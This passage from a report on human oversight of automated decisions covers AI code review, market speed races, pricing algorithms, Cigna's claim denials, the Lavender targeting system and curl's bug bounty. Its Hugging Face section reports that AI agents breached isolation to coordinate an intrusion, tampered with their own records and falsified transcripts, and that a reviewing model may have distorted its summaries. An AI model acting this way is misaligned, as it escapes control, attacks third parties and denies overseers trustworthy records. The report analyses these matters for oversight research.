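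Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted an AI reviewer GitHub introduced in February 2025. Reviews of human submissions became more efficient, but the number of submissions rose sharply, and maintainers, who look after a project and decide what to merge, had more work than before. Human submissions later declined, while submissions from automated accounts remained elevated and took longer to review. Most of these accounts followed fixed rules and were not AI agents.

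Romanchuk and Bondar assume that automated checks leave the number of decisions unchanged. Here the number rose, apparently because quick feedback made submitting requests more attractive. The human still made the final decision on each request, so she had more decisions to make.

### What reviewers report

Logs don't record how well a reviewer understood what she approved. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 others. One interviewee said of his colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Of the survey respondents who compared their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common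 for 47% and less common for 19%.

Almost half of reviewers (49%) also said that authors now more often failed to explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happened less often. This weakens a safeguard that readers of review statistics take for granted, which is that the author understands the code. A developer who wrote her own code understood it even if the reviewer only glanced at it. If she submits an agent's work unread and an AI tool approves it, perhaps nobody understands it.

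Among those asked about AI review tools, 78% said the tools had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said they had become faster. Yet people who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, though this may be because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient. A review can improve and still be insufficient, as in the earlier example of the automated test.

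Only 9% of the developers invited took part, and frustrated reviewers may have been more willing to answer. The burden also seems uneven. The interviewees, most of whom had unusually heavy review loads, complained that authors ignored their comments, whereas survey respondents on balance said this had become less common.

Reviewers can protect themselves by being selective. In a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, Rahman and colleagues found that people wanted AI-written requests to change code to be limited in scope and to come with a reason, evidence that the change worked, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. They were inclined to postpone or reject requests that lacked these, but did not reject requests merely because AI wrote them. This selectiveness may hurt newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories in which one-time contributors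 were about 18% less successful at getting their changes merged than the study's model predicted they would have been without the influx of AI-generated work.

### Lost control or sensible delegation

A company that stops having people read every code change may have lost control of its software, or may have spared them unnecessary work. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, its reviewers have either lost real authority or knowingly delegated the small decisions.

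Several findings favour delegating some review to AI. At the company in He and colleagues' study, people still commented on more changes than before, and the available measures of quality did not decline. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. If an AI tool reliably catches misnamed variables, a person gains nothing by looking for them too.

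Other findings fit poorly with the idea that delegating checks was a free choice. Reviewers who had delegated the unimportant checks would have little reason to say that their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. At the company, human coverage fell as the queue grew, which looks more like overload than a plan. Management's target counted merged requests, so its main measure of success did not reflect the change in who was checking. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of work that models drive.

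The two readings may also be true of different people. A manager who approves a rule for automatic merging keeps control of the policy, while the reviewers who used to decide on each change lose that power. On the present evidence, overload probably started the shift at this company, and deliberate routing then made it permanent.

Better measurements could show whether people are delegating by risk or are overwhelmed. If they are delegating by risk, the changes that skip human review should be small, easy to reverse and unrelated to payments or passwords. If they are overwhelmed, a given kind of change should be less likely to get a human review in weeks when the queue is long. Companies already have the data to test this. He et al. show that AI-labelled requests were about as likely as others to get a human review after accounting for author, month and size, but this doesn't tell us whether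 the risky ones did.

A company could also have experienced developers closely examine two random samples of changes, one that people had already reviewed and one that no person had. The samples would have to be large. If 1% of changes had serious faults, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten faulty changes, enough to reveal a threefold difference between the groups but not a 20% difference.

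Bodkin and colleagues discuss two other proposals. In one, a company traces each defect back to find what human and automated review it had received, how serious it was and how long it took to surface. In the other, testers direct an AI system to sabotage the work and see whether the usual oversight catches it. Bodkin and colleagues object that the first method produces results late and that the second mostly tests automated oversight, not people's understanding. They would rather have auditors question the people responsible. This report covers that remedy later, with the technical aids.

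Delegation also has to be reversible. A company could test this by switching off its AI reviewer for a week to see whether people could still do the job. They might fail because there were too few of them, which hiring could fix, or because they no longer knew how.

### Whether reliance erodes the skill to check

The best-known evidence on this comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool. They compared only examinations done without the tool, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at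 least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The obvious explanation is that doctors who had got used to the markers searched less well without them. The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so other changes over those months could also have contributed. The doctors were busier, for example. The centres recorded 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill practised for years. A lapse in vigilance seems at least as likely as a loss of skill, and a doctor could recover from it much sooner.

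Some experimental evidence exists for programmers, though it concerns learning a skill rather than losing one. Bodkin and colleagues report that Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave or denied AI help to developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help ended up with a weaker grasp of the concepts and were worse at reading code and finding faults in it, both of which a reviewer has to do. On average, they did not work significantly faster.

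Developers used to learn partly by reviewing code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% said their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring than before (19% disagreed), and 50% said review had become less useful for learning new ways to code (28% disagreed). One senior interviewee described himself as a "pass through" between the AI that had written the code and the AI that would correct it. Developers were split on whether review still helped them keep up their understanding of the code as a whole.

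So far, the damage is clearer in how people train than in how well experts perform. Only 8% of respondents had never reviewed code without AI available, so the survey provides little evidence about the generation that would be most affected. To test whether relying on AI weakens reviewers' skills, researchers could plant known faults in code and count how many the same reviewers catch without help before and after a year of relying on AI. The study would also need a comparison group whose workload grew just as much.

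## Market data: what faster trading and pricing are worth

Market data can show how much a faster machine is worth to its owner, which workplace records don't. On a stock exchange, firms race to act first on news that all of them can see, and researchers can work out how much the winner gained and from whom. Online shops also differ in speed, with some changing their prices within the hour and their rivals once a week.

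### Taking a stale quote

A market maker is a firm that continually offers to buy and sell a share. It earns the difference between the two prices, called the spread. Suppose a market maker offers to buy shares in an index fund at £10.00 and to sell 1,000 of them at £10.02. The index jumps, and each share is now worth £10.06, so the offer to sell is stale. The market maker's computer sends a message to cancel it while a rival's computer sends an order to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, and the rival's message arrives 10 millionths of a second earlier. The rival pays £10.02 for shares worth £10.06 and gains £40 at the market maker's expense.

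This is latency arbitrage. Both firms saw the news at the same moment and understood it equally well. Being as fast as everyone else would not have protected the market maker either. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) explain in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* that if $N$ firms are equally fast, the market maker is trying to cancel its quote while the other $N-1$ are trying to buy, so it loses with probability $(N-1)/N$, or nine times in ten when there are ten firms.

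The market maker recovers the loss by widening its spread. If it loses £40 once for every 20 ordinary trades, it has to earn another £2 on each of them, so investors who never take part in a race pay for the loss.

### What the races cost

For a long time nobody could measure these races, because ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to buy or cancel, which don't change the list of current offers. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses data obtained through Britain's financial regulator that include these attempts. The data contain all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015.

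The study counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers for the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon to be a reply to the first, which usually meant within about 180 microseconds (millionths of a second). The exchange typically took 150 microseconds to answer a message, and the fastest firms took 29 more to react.

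By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have arrived close enough together to look like a race. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. A share's races together took 0.043 seconds of the day but accounted for 22% of trading volume.

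An average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all trading outside races, the winnings came to about 0.005%, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that removing latency arbitrage would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. They extrapolated that total from nine weeks of trading on one exchange, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. They consider the cost too small to matter in ordinary households' savings decisions, but significant for large investors.

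The gains are concentrated in six firms, which won 82% of the races. In the most common type of trade, which made up 34% of the volume in races, one of a subset of four of these firms took an offer from someone outside the six. The same six also lost most often, since slower firms were hardly ever close enough behind to be counted as losers.

The $5 billion is not all profit, because the firms pay some of it to suppliers of microwave links and specialised hardware, and for space next to the exchange's computers. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that competition among fast traders raised the speed needed to capture the gains from speed without eliminating those gains. A firm that keeps up may therefore earn little from its latest investment, yet it would lose a great deal if it stopped investing while its rivals continued.

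### Automation also made trading cheaper

Investors have also gained from automation. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, cites evidence that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human to electronic trading lowered costs overall, but add that most of the decline seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people on trading floors. The benefit to investors is less clear for the later race to cut trading times from thousandths of a second to millionths.

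The effect of speed seems to depend on who gets it. Indriawan and colleagues cite three natural experiments. When market makers in Sweden could buy a faster connection, which helped them manage their holdings, trading costs fell by 2%. A faster exchange system in Japan lowered trading costs by 10%. But in the United States, costs fell by 2.6% when rain disrupted the links that some firms used for latency arbitrage. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) summarises a theoretical result that fits this pattern. A faster exchange lets market makers update stale prices sooner but also exposes them to more races, so it widens spreads only if news arrives often relative to ordinary orders.

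An investor can lose a little money to the fastest firms and still trade more cheaply than she could have through a human broker on a trading floor.

### Slowing the market down

The best-known remedy is the frequent batch auction, which Budish and two other economists proposed before he worked on the London data. The exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all at a single price, so arriving first within the interval brings no advantage. *Libra* (2019) works out the odds for two traders who want the same bargain. If one is slower by $d$, the batches last $L$, and chance decides between orders in the same batch, then the slower trader wins with probability

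$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{L-d}{L}.$$

A trader who is one millisecond slower than her rival always loses in a continuous market. If the market instead processes orders in batches, she wins 25% of the time when each batch covers two milliseconds, 33% when it covers three and 49.5% when it covers a hundred.

The same formula shows why trading is a poor analogy for human oversight. Batches of a tenth of a second can even out differences in speed between machines, but the bank officer in the earlier example needs four minutes to understand a file. Batches would have to last 40 minutes for her to win 45% of races against a machine that needed no time, and prices would be badly out of date by then. Latency arbitrage is strong evidence that acting first is profitable even when everyone understands the same facts, but it provides almost no evidence about people who are slow because they need to understand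 something.

The best test of batch auctions comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange matched orders every five seconds until March 2020 and then switched to continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues compared its 100 largest stocks with similar ones in South Korea. After the switch, market makers lost 36% more from prices moving against them just after a trade, as the theory of latency arbitrage predicts. Their other costs and profits fell by 11%, possibly because they could now adjust their holdings at any moment. Overall, investors' trading costs rose by 5%, though in the less heavily traded of these stocks the two effects cancelled out. The pandemic began at the same time, so the result depends heavily on the Korean comparison and on excluding the worst months.

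Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) draws the opposite conclusion from the same switch, reporting that spreads fell and the number of shares on offer more than doubled. Citadel Securities is a market maker with a stake in continuous trading. Aldridge, whose company develops a rival to batch auctions, describes a 2026 study by Lee, Riccò and Wang in which trading in small and medium-sized companies also became easier and prices more efficient. But faster traders captured more of those gains, and individual investors in the smaller stocks lost more.

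Longer intervals also have a drawback, because news that arrives just after an auction can't affect prices until the next one. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the Taiwanese market improved overall between 2010 and 2014, when the exchange shortened its interval from 25 seconds to 5. The best interval is probably longer than the microseconds that decide a trading race but shorter than the minutes a person would need to react.

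Major exchanges have not replaced continuous trading with batch auctions. They earn money from trading volume, which rose in Taiwan after the switch to continuous trading, so they have a reason to keep the speed races that batch auctions could remove. Some European exchanges run batch auctions alongside continuous trading, but these auctions depend on the faster market for their prices. According to Aldridge, the European regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in them copied their prices from other markets.

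Exchanges can also delay orders. The American exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. This protects orders that the exchange itself reprices, because it can reprice them before a sniper's order gets through. It doesn't help a market maker who has to cancel an order, because the cancellation is delayed too. A delay at one exchange may also push traders to others. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* cites a model in which better-informed traders gather on the exchange without the delay.

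Trading halts can give people time to assess sudden price moves. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to research that Aldridge cites, high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but amplified it as other offers to trade disappeared. An automatic rule stopped trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards, though the pause may not have caused the recovery. Regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual stocks whose prices move too far too quickly. These pauses typically last five minutes, which is long enough for a person to read the news and look for an obvious error.

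The effect of a halt is hard to measure because halts occur only when prices are already moving sharply. Jagannathan (2022) provides indirect evidence from a simulation that matched a continuous market's orders in batches. One-second batches produced nearly the same trades and prices as the continuous market, while one-minute batches made crashes significantly less severe. Real traders would have sent different orders under different rules, so the simulation does not forecast how batching would work in practice. Pauses also harm some investors. TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity* reports that Taiwan shortened its cooling-off periods after investors complained that they could not rebalance their portfolios during sell-offs.

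### Shops that reprice by the hour

In retail, a faster firm can gain without taking anything from its slower rival. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers changed prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday mornings. The fastest firms reacted quickly when slower ones changed a price. For the same products, the daily firm's prices were 10% higher than the fastest firm's, and the weekly firms' prices were about 30% higher.

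A simple case of their model shows how speed could produce this. Two shops sell similar pills that cost them nothing. Each sells

$$100 - 8p + 6q$$

packs a day, where $p$ is its own price in dollars and $q$ is its rival's. If both set prices at the same moment, each charges $10. Now suppose that one shop has software that answers any price change before a customer buys. When the slow shop cuts its price by a dollar, the fast shop's most profitable reply is to cut its own by 37.5 cents, which wins back about two of the eight customers the cut would have gained. Price cuts therefore become less attractive to the slow shop, and it raises its price instead. The fast shop follows part of the way and undercuts it.

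| | Slow shop | Fast shop |
|---|---|---|
| Price if both move together | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Price if one reacts at once | $11.96 | $10.73 |
| Daily profit if both move together | $800 | $800 |
| Daily profit if one reacts at once | $822 | $922 |

The shops never communicate or punish each other for breaking a deal. The slow shop knows that the fast shop's software will respond. Customers pay higher prices, so both shops earn more than before, especially the fast one. The slow shop has no reason to catch up if that would only bring both prices back to $10. So in Brown and MacKay's model, firms that can choose how often to change prices end up with different speeds. Faster pricing is also fairly cheap. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown mention a service that charges $79 a month for hourly repricing and $249 for reactions within 90 seconds.

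The retailers' prices are consistent with the model, but a retailer that updates prices weekly may also charge more because its customers are loyal or don't compare prices. Brown and MacKay fitted the model to their data and estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered consumers' benefit from their purchases by 4%. These figures come from a simulation, since nobody observed the same five retailers without those differences.

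In Brown and MacKay's model, prices can rise as high as a cartel would set them if every firm uses software that reacts to its rivals. They also cite a study of petrol stations that found higher prices only where both stations in a two-station market had adopted better pricing technology. Either the mechanism in their model or collusion could explain that result.

In their other example, the price of a book on Amazon reached nearly $24 million because nobody was watching it or had set a maximum. One seller set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's, so each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. From a starting price of $100, reaching $24 million would take about 52 rounds. By the data-rate theorem, a person could have kept the price under control with about a third of a bit per round, so bandwidth wasn't the problem.

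### Agents that bargain for people

Shoppers might defend themselves with their own software. In recent experiments where AI agents bargained for imaginary buyers and sellers, the better agent sometimes won more for its side. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had agents haggle over consumer goods, where every dollar the buyer saved was a dollar less for the seller. Within the Qwen family of models, larger models got better deals in both roles. The choice of the seller's model affected the outcome more than the choice of the buyer's. If this holds in real markets, a shop with a strong agent would have an advantage that customers couldn't easily cancel by paying for a better agent themselves.

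Other results are less consistent. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the most capable model, GPT-5.2, tended towards balanced deals, and two smaller models got the buyer a larger share than GPT-5.2 did when there was more money to divide. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested haggling over a house. The small model GPT-4.1-nano often captured all of the available gain as the seller, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even when the scenario gave it the stronger position.

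A more capable agent therefore doesn't necessarily do more to advance the interests of the person paying for it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, that person may get a better-informed subordinate whose aims are no closer to their own. These experiments compared the models' skill, not their speed. Several of the models are already old, so the rankings probably won't last.

The buyer's difficulty in judging her agent's work may last longer. If she sees only the final price, she can't tell whether the agent bargained well or gave in early. A company that runs thousands of negotiations can compare the results and replace a weak agent, but a family buying one house has no other results to compare with its own.

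## Case reports: approvals in seconds and records too long to read

Journalists have reported that professionals at an American health insurer and in the Israeli military approved a computer's proposals too fast to examine them. In two other cases, investigators had more records than they could read, and software maintainers had more bug reports than they could comfortably check.

### Cigna's medical claims

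Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses software called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to check bills for some routine tests and treatments. The software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays. If not, a Cigna doctor signs a refusal, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

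In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed refusals of claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months of 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which at that average would have taken her about 40 hours, a working week. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 refusals took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. Both per-claim times are presumably the time for a batch divided by the number of claims in it, not the time a doctor spent looking at each claim.

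Unlike the bank officer in the earlier example, who could not keep up with her files, Cigna's doctors were never supposed to read theirs, as former executives describe the system. An ordinary refusal went through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as the tests themselves, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims unread. The expense of human review had therefore worked in patients' favour. PxDx changed the default for mismatched claims from paying them unread to refusing them unread. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test. It added the test to PxDx after its officials estimated that doing so would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal.

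Reading the files for 300,000 claims, at four minutes each, would have kept nearly 60 doctors busy full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told the reporters that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors.

Cigna calls the story "riddled with factual errors". It says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures and applies only after treatment, so it never denies anyone care. Cigna also says the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. If a claim is refused, the physician can resubmit it with a corrected diagnosis code, and an in-network physician should not bill the patient for it. According to Cigna, savings go to employers and other clients, and its doctors have no incentive to refuse claims. In a press release issued three days after patients sued, Cigna (2023) likewise presents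 PxDx as a way to pay physicians faster.

Most of this is compatible with the reported figures. The 94% refers to claims that the software paid, and the 1.2 seconds to claims that doctors refused. If the 300,000 refusals were the remaining 6%, PxDx handled about 5 million claims in those two months. The conflict is over whether doctors review the claims whose codes don't match. Cigna says they do, but Muney said that no doctor or nurse does.

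Cigna also denies that PxDx involves algorithms or artificial intelligence. It is probably right about AI, since the software only matches codes against a list, but a procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. The dispute matters little here because, if the reporting is accurate, a lookup table more than a decade old was enough to leave the doctors with only formal authority, not real authority.

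The case also illustrates the imbalance between a person and an organisation with faster machines. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that Cigna had refused to cover. Cigna rejected his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Few people would persist that long over a few hundred dollars, so a low appeal rate is poor evidence that the refusals were correct. A Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

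### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their complaint repeats the figure of 1.2 seconds but apparently takes it from the news report, so it is not an independent source. In its formal answer to the court, Cigna (2025) denies the paragraph containing that figure but admits using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found that Cigna's PxDx process had never handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer said that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that there were none on record for these three. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna often conceals its use of PxDx, but had no evidence. Patients can't see which process refused their claims, so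 those who sue depend on the insurer's records to find out.

Courthouse News reports that the judge, Dale Drozd, let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty proceed. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Drozd reasoned that a process in which "a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms entitling them to payment. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Drozd ruled on how the law would treat the alleged practice without deciding whether Cigna's doctors followed it.

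No trial has taken place. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on 24 August, Cigna and the two remaining plaintiffs asked for a few more weeks. Under their proposed schedule, the plaintiffs would ask on 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class of patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

In the case about unread files, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. One lawyer reading a page a minute would need about 17 years of full-time work to finish. The lawyers can't read them all, and the two sides have agreed on a procedure in which software helps people sort the documents.

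### Lavender

In April 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call about approvals that, unlike refused payments, could not be reversed on appeal. The officers had worked with Lavender, a system that they said the military used in Gaza to pick out suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as targets for air strikes.

The journalist Yuval Abraham based the report on anonymous accounts from six officers. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000. An officer would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. One officer said he had contributed nothing except a stamp of approval.

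The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine independently whether each target is legitimate.

Even when a directive like this requires independent examination, officers under pressure could spend 20 seconds on it, and the military has not published the logs that would show how long the examinations took. The disputes over whether Lavender is AI or a database and whether PxDx is an algorithm matter less than whether the person approving had examined anything that could have changed the decision.

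The officers said they checked so little because their commanders allowed it, not because they could read no faster. By their account, intelligence staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender about 90% accurate, and the military then let officers rely on its lists. Commanders therefore had an estimate of the error rate, as the bank officer could get by sampling, and they accepted it. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender had marked about 3,700 of them wrongly, although being marked did not necessarily lead to an attack.

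The officers checked that a target was male as a proxy for whether the system had correctly identified a militant. This could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian who shared a militant's name or used his old phone. The case is mainly about people overseeing a machine, but the commanders who had accepted the error rate and decided how much checking to require held most of the authority the officers lacked. The people on the list did not know they were on it and had no way to object.

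### The Hugging Face investigation

The Cigna and Lavender reports depended on people who disclosed what their organisations had kept private. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI itself invited outsiders to examine the incident, but they struggled with the amount of material it gave them.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents took part in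 the attack.

About 63,000 of these items were messages. At only ten seconds each, they would take 175 hours to read. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, which would leave five for about 6,000 files and the much larger second source, some 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning, often over many millions of tokens. Even at an average of one million tokens, the transcripts would contain nearly a billion words and take one person about 34 years to read full-time.

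Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents, many of which directed other agents, searched for patterns and selected a few passages for the investigators to read themselves. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, fast enough in principle to process 1.3 billion tokens in just over three minutes. The investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

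They do not report how much time this saved, but they say that AI let them understand the incident "dramatically faster" and that a similar investigation without it would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. They believe that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the AI's errors and written more useful reports.

Some of those errors were basic. For an early chart, an agent missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The results also depended on how strictly the AI applied a definition. In the main analysis, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering their own records, while earlier, looser criteria gave about 50%.

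The summaries also tended to favor the agent they described. One did not make clear that an agent's behavior had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI agent review the same behavior, and it suggested that the first summary might have overstated how serious the behavior was, partly because other agents in the incident had approved. The investigators detected no deliberate lie in either account.

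The investigators nevertheless warn that GPT-5.6 Sol may have lied to them or deliberately given a distorted picture, and they were not confident that they would have noticed. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on this same model. The investigators tried to check its work by hand, but it had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often hard to understand, and they had to defer to it on many points. AI assistance had reduced a billion words to an amount that one person could read in a few days, but three people could not verify it in that time.

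They could check some things without reading everything. To find out how complete the transcripts were, they tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages. They were less certain that the transcripts were genuine throughout. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them. All the falsifications they found were small tests, but a more skilful one would have been harder to find.

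The investigators were outsiders, and OpenAI controlled much of what they could examine. It set the dates and agreed with them on seven questions, one of which it had asked them to add. Their remit did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say that this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. OpenAI published its own account, which they had not seen beforehand.

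They describe OpenAI as forthcoming, and they took no payment apart from the credits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a broader search, and they revised their report substantially. The larger set was more representative, but they had to rely more on OpenAI's model to read it.

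### The curl bug bounty

Outsiders can also send a team more than it can review. A small group maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid a bounty to anyone who reported a genuine security flaw. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments at the end of January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many apparently written by AI.

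Stenberg had written on his blog in July 2025 that three or four members of the security team would look at each report, and that each might spend between half an hour and three hours on it. A false report could be long, polite and technically phrased, so the team had to investigate before dismissing it. According to Stenberg, the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. If each report took three hours of the team's time in total, the time spent per real vulnerability would have risen from about 20 hours to 60.

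Here the organisation is the slower party, and the person with the faster machine may be someone hoping for a few hundred dollars. The sender can produce a report in minutes and loses nothing if it is wrong. The maintainers can't safely ignore these reports, because one might describe a flaw that exposes millions of users. They still decided what counted as a vulnerability, but checking the reports took time they could have spent on the program.

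Ending the bounty changed the senders' incentives without requiring anyone to read faster. It also took a reward from honest researchers, whose reports had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in payments. AI was only part of the problem. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to list possible faults in curl, and the maintainers made dozens of fixes as a result. His list seems to have been useful because he used the tools competently and sorted the output before sending it.

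Stenberg writes as a recipient of the reports, and he could not always tell whether AI had written one. The prospect of a bounty encouraged people to submit worthless reports even before language models existed. The falling share of valid reports shows that the team's work became less productive, but not how much of the decline was due to AI and how much to a growing number of careless human submitters.

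### Selection, secrecy and missing comparisons

One well-documented case can disprove the assumption that a human signature implies human judgement. It can also reveal motives that don't appear in statistics. A log of approval times would show only that Cigna's doctors signed quickly, but a company presentation showed that officials had estimated in advance how much money additional refusals would save.

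The cases are much weaker evidence of how common such practices are. Reporters learn about a system when it upsets someone who works with it or is harmed by it, so fast approvals that cause no trouble rarely become news, and the known cases are worse than average. But secrecy makes the cases look fewer than they are, because a company that keeps its records private may never appear among them. Insurance executives told ProPublica that systems similar to PxDx have existed throughout the industry. Muney said he had built one at UnitedHealthcare, but the company did not directly say whether it uses such a system.

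Secrecy also affects investigations that a company permits. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who depend on future invitations have a reason to be tactful, and readers can't tell what they would have written otherwise.

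Speed alone doesn't prove that the decisions were wrong. If Cigna's list of diagnoses were perfect, a doctor would add nothing by opening the file, and 1.2 seconds would be enough. There is no figure for how many of the 300,000 refusals a doctor would have reversed after reading the file. In a letter to Cigna, Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a rate of about 80% for overturned denials, but ProPublica explains that this rate concerned prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before treatment. She said her inference held only if the figures were representative of Cigna's other business.

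Independent doctors could review a random sample of 1,000 PxDx refusals and another 1,000 from Cigna's ordinary review. At four minutes per refusal, each sample would take only about 67 hours. If the doctors reversed 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, and the two groups involved similar claims, the quick signatures would probably have cost patients money they were owed. For Lavender, the equivalent test would compare targets approved in 20 seconds with the results of a full examination of the same people. Only the military could supply the records for that, whereas a court might order Cigna to produce the claims it refused.

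## Law and policy: oversight duties, disclosure, audits and a slower pace

A government that wants to prevent approvals like those at Cigna can require companies to have someone who can overrule the machine, which affects who decides. Disclosure rules and audits affect who knows, and a slower pace of AI development affects who acts first.

### What European law requires of overseers

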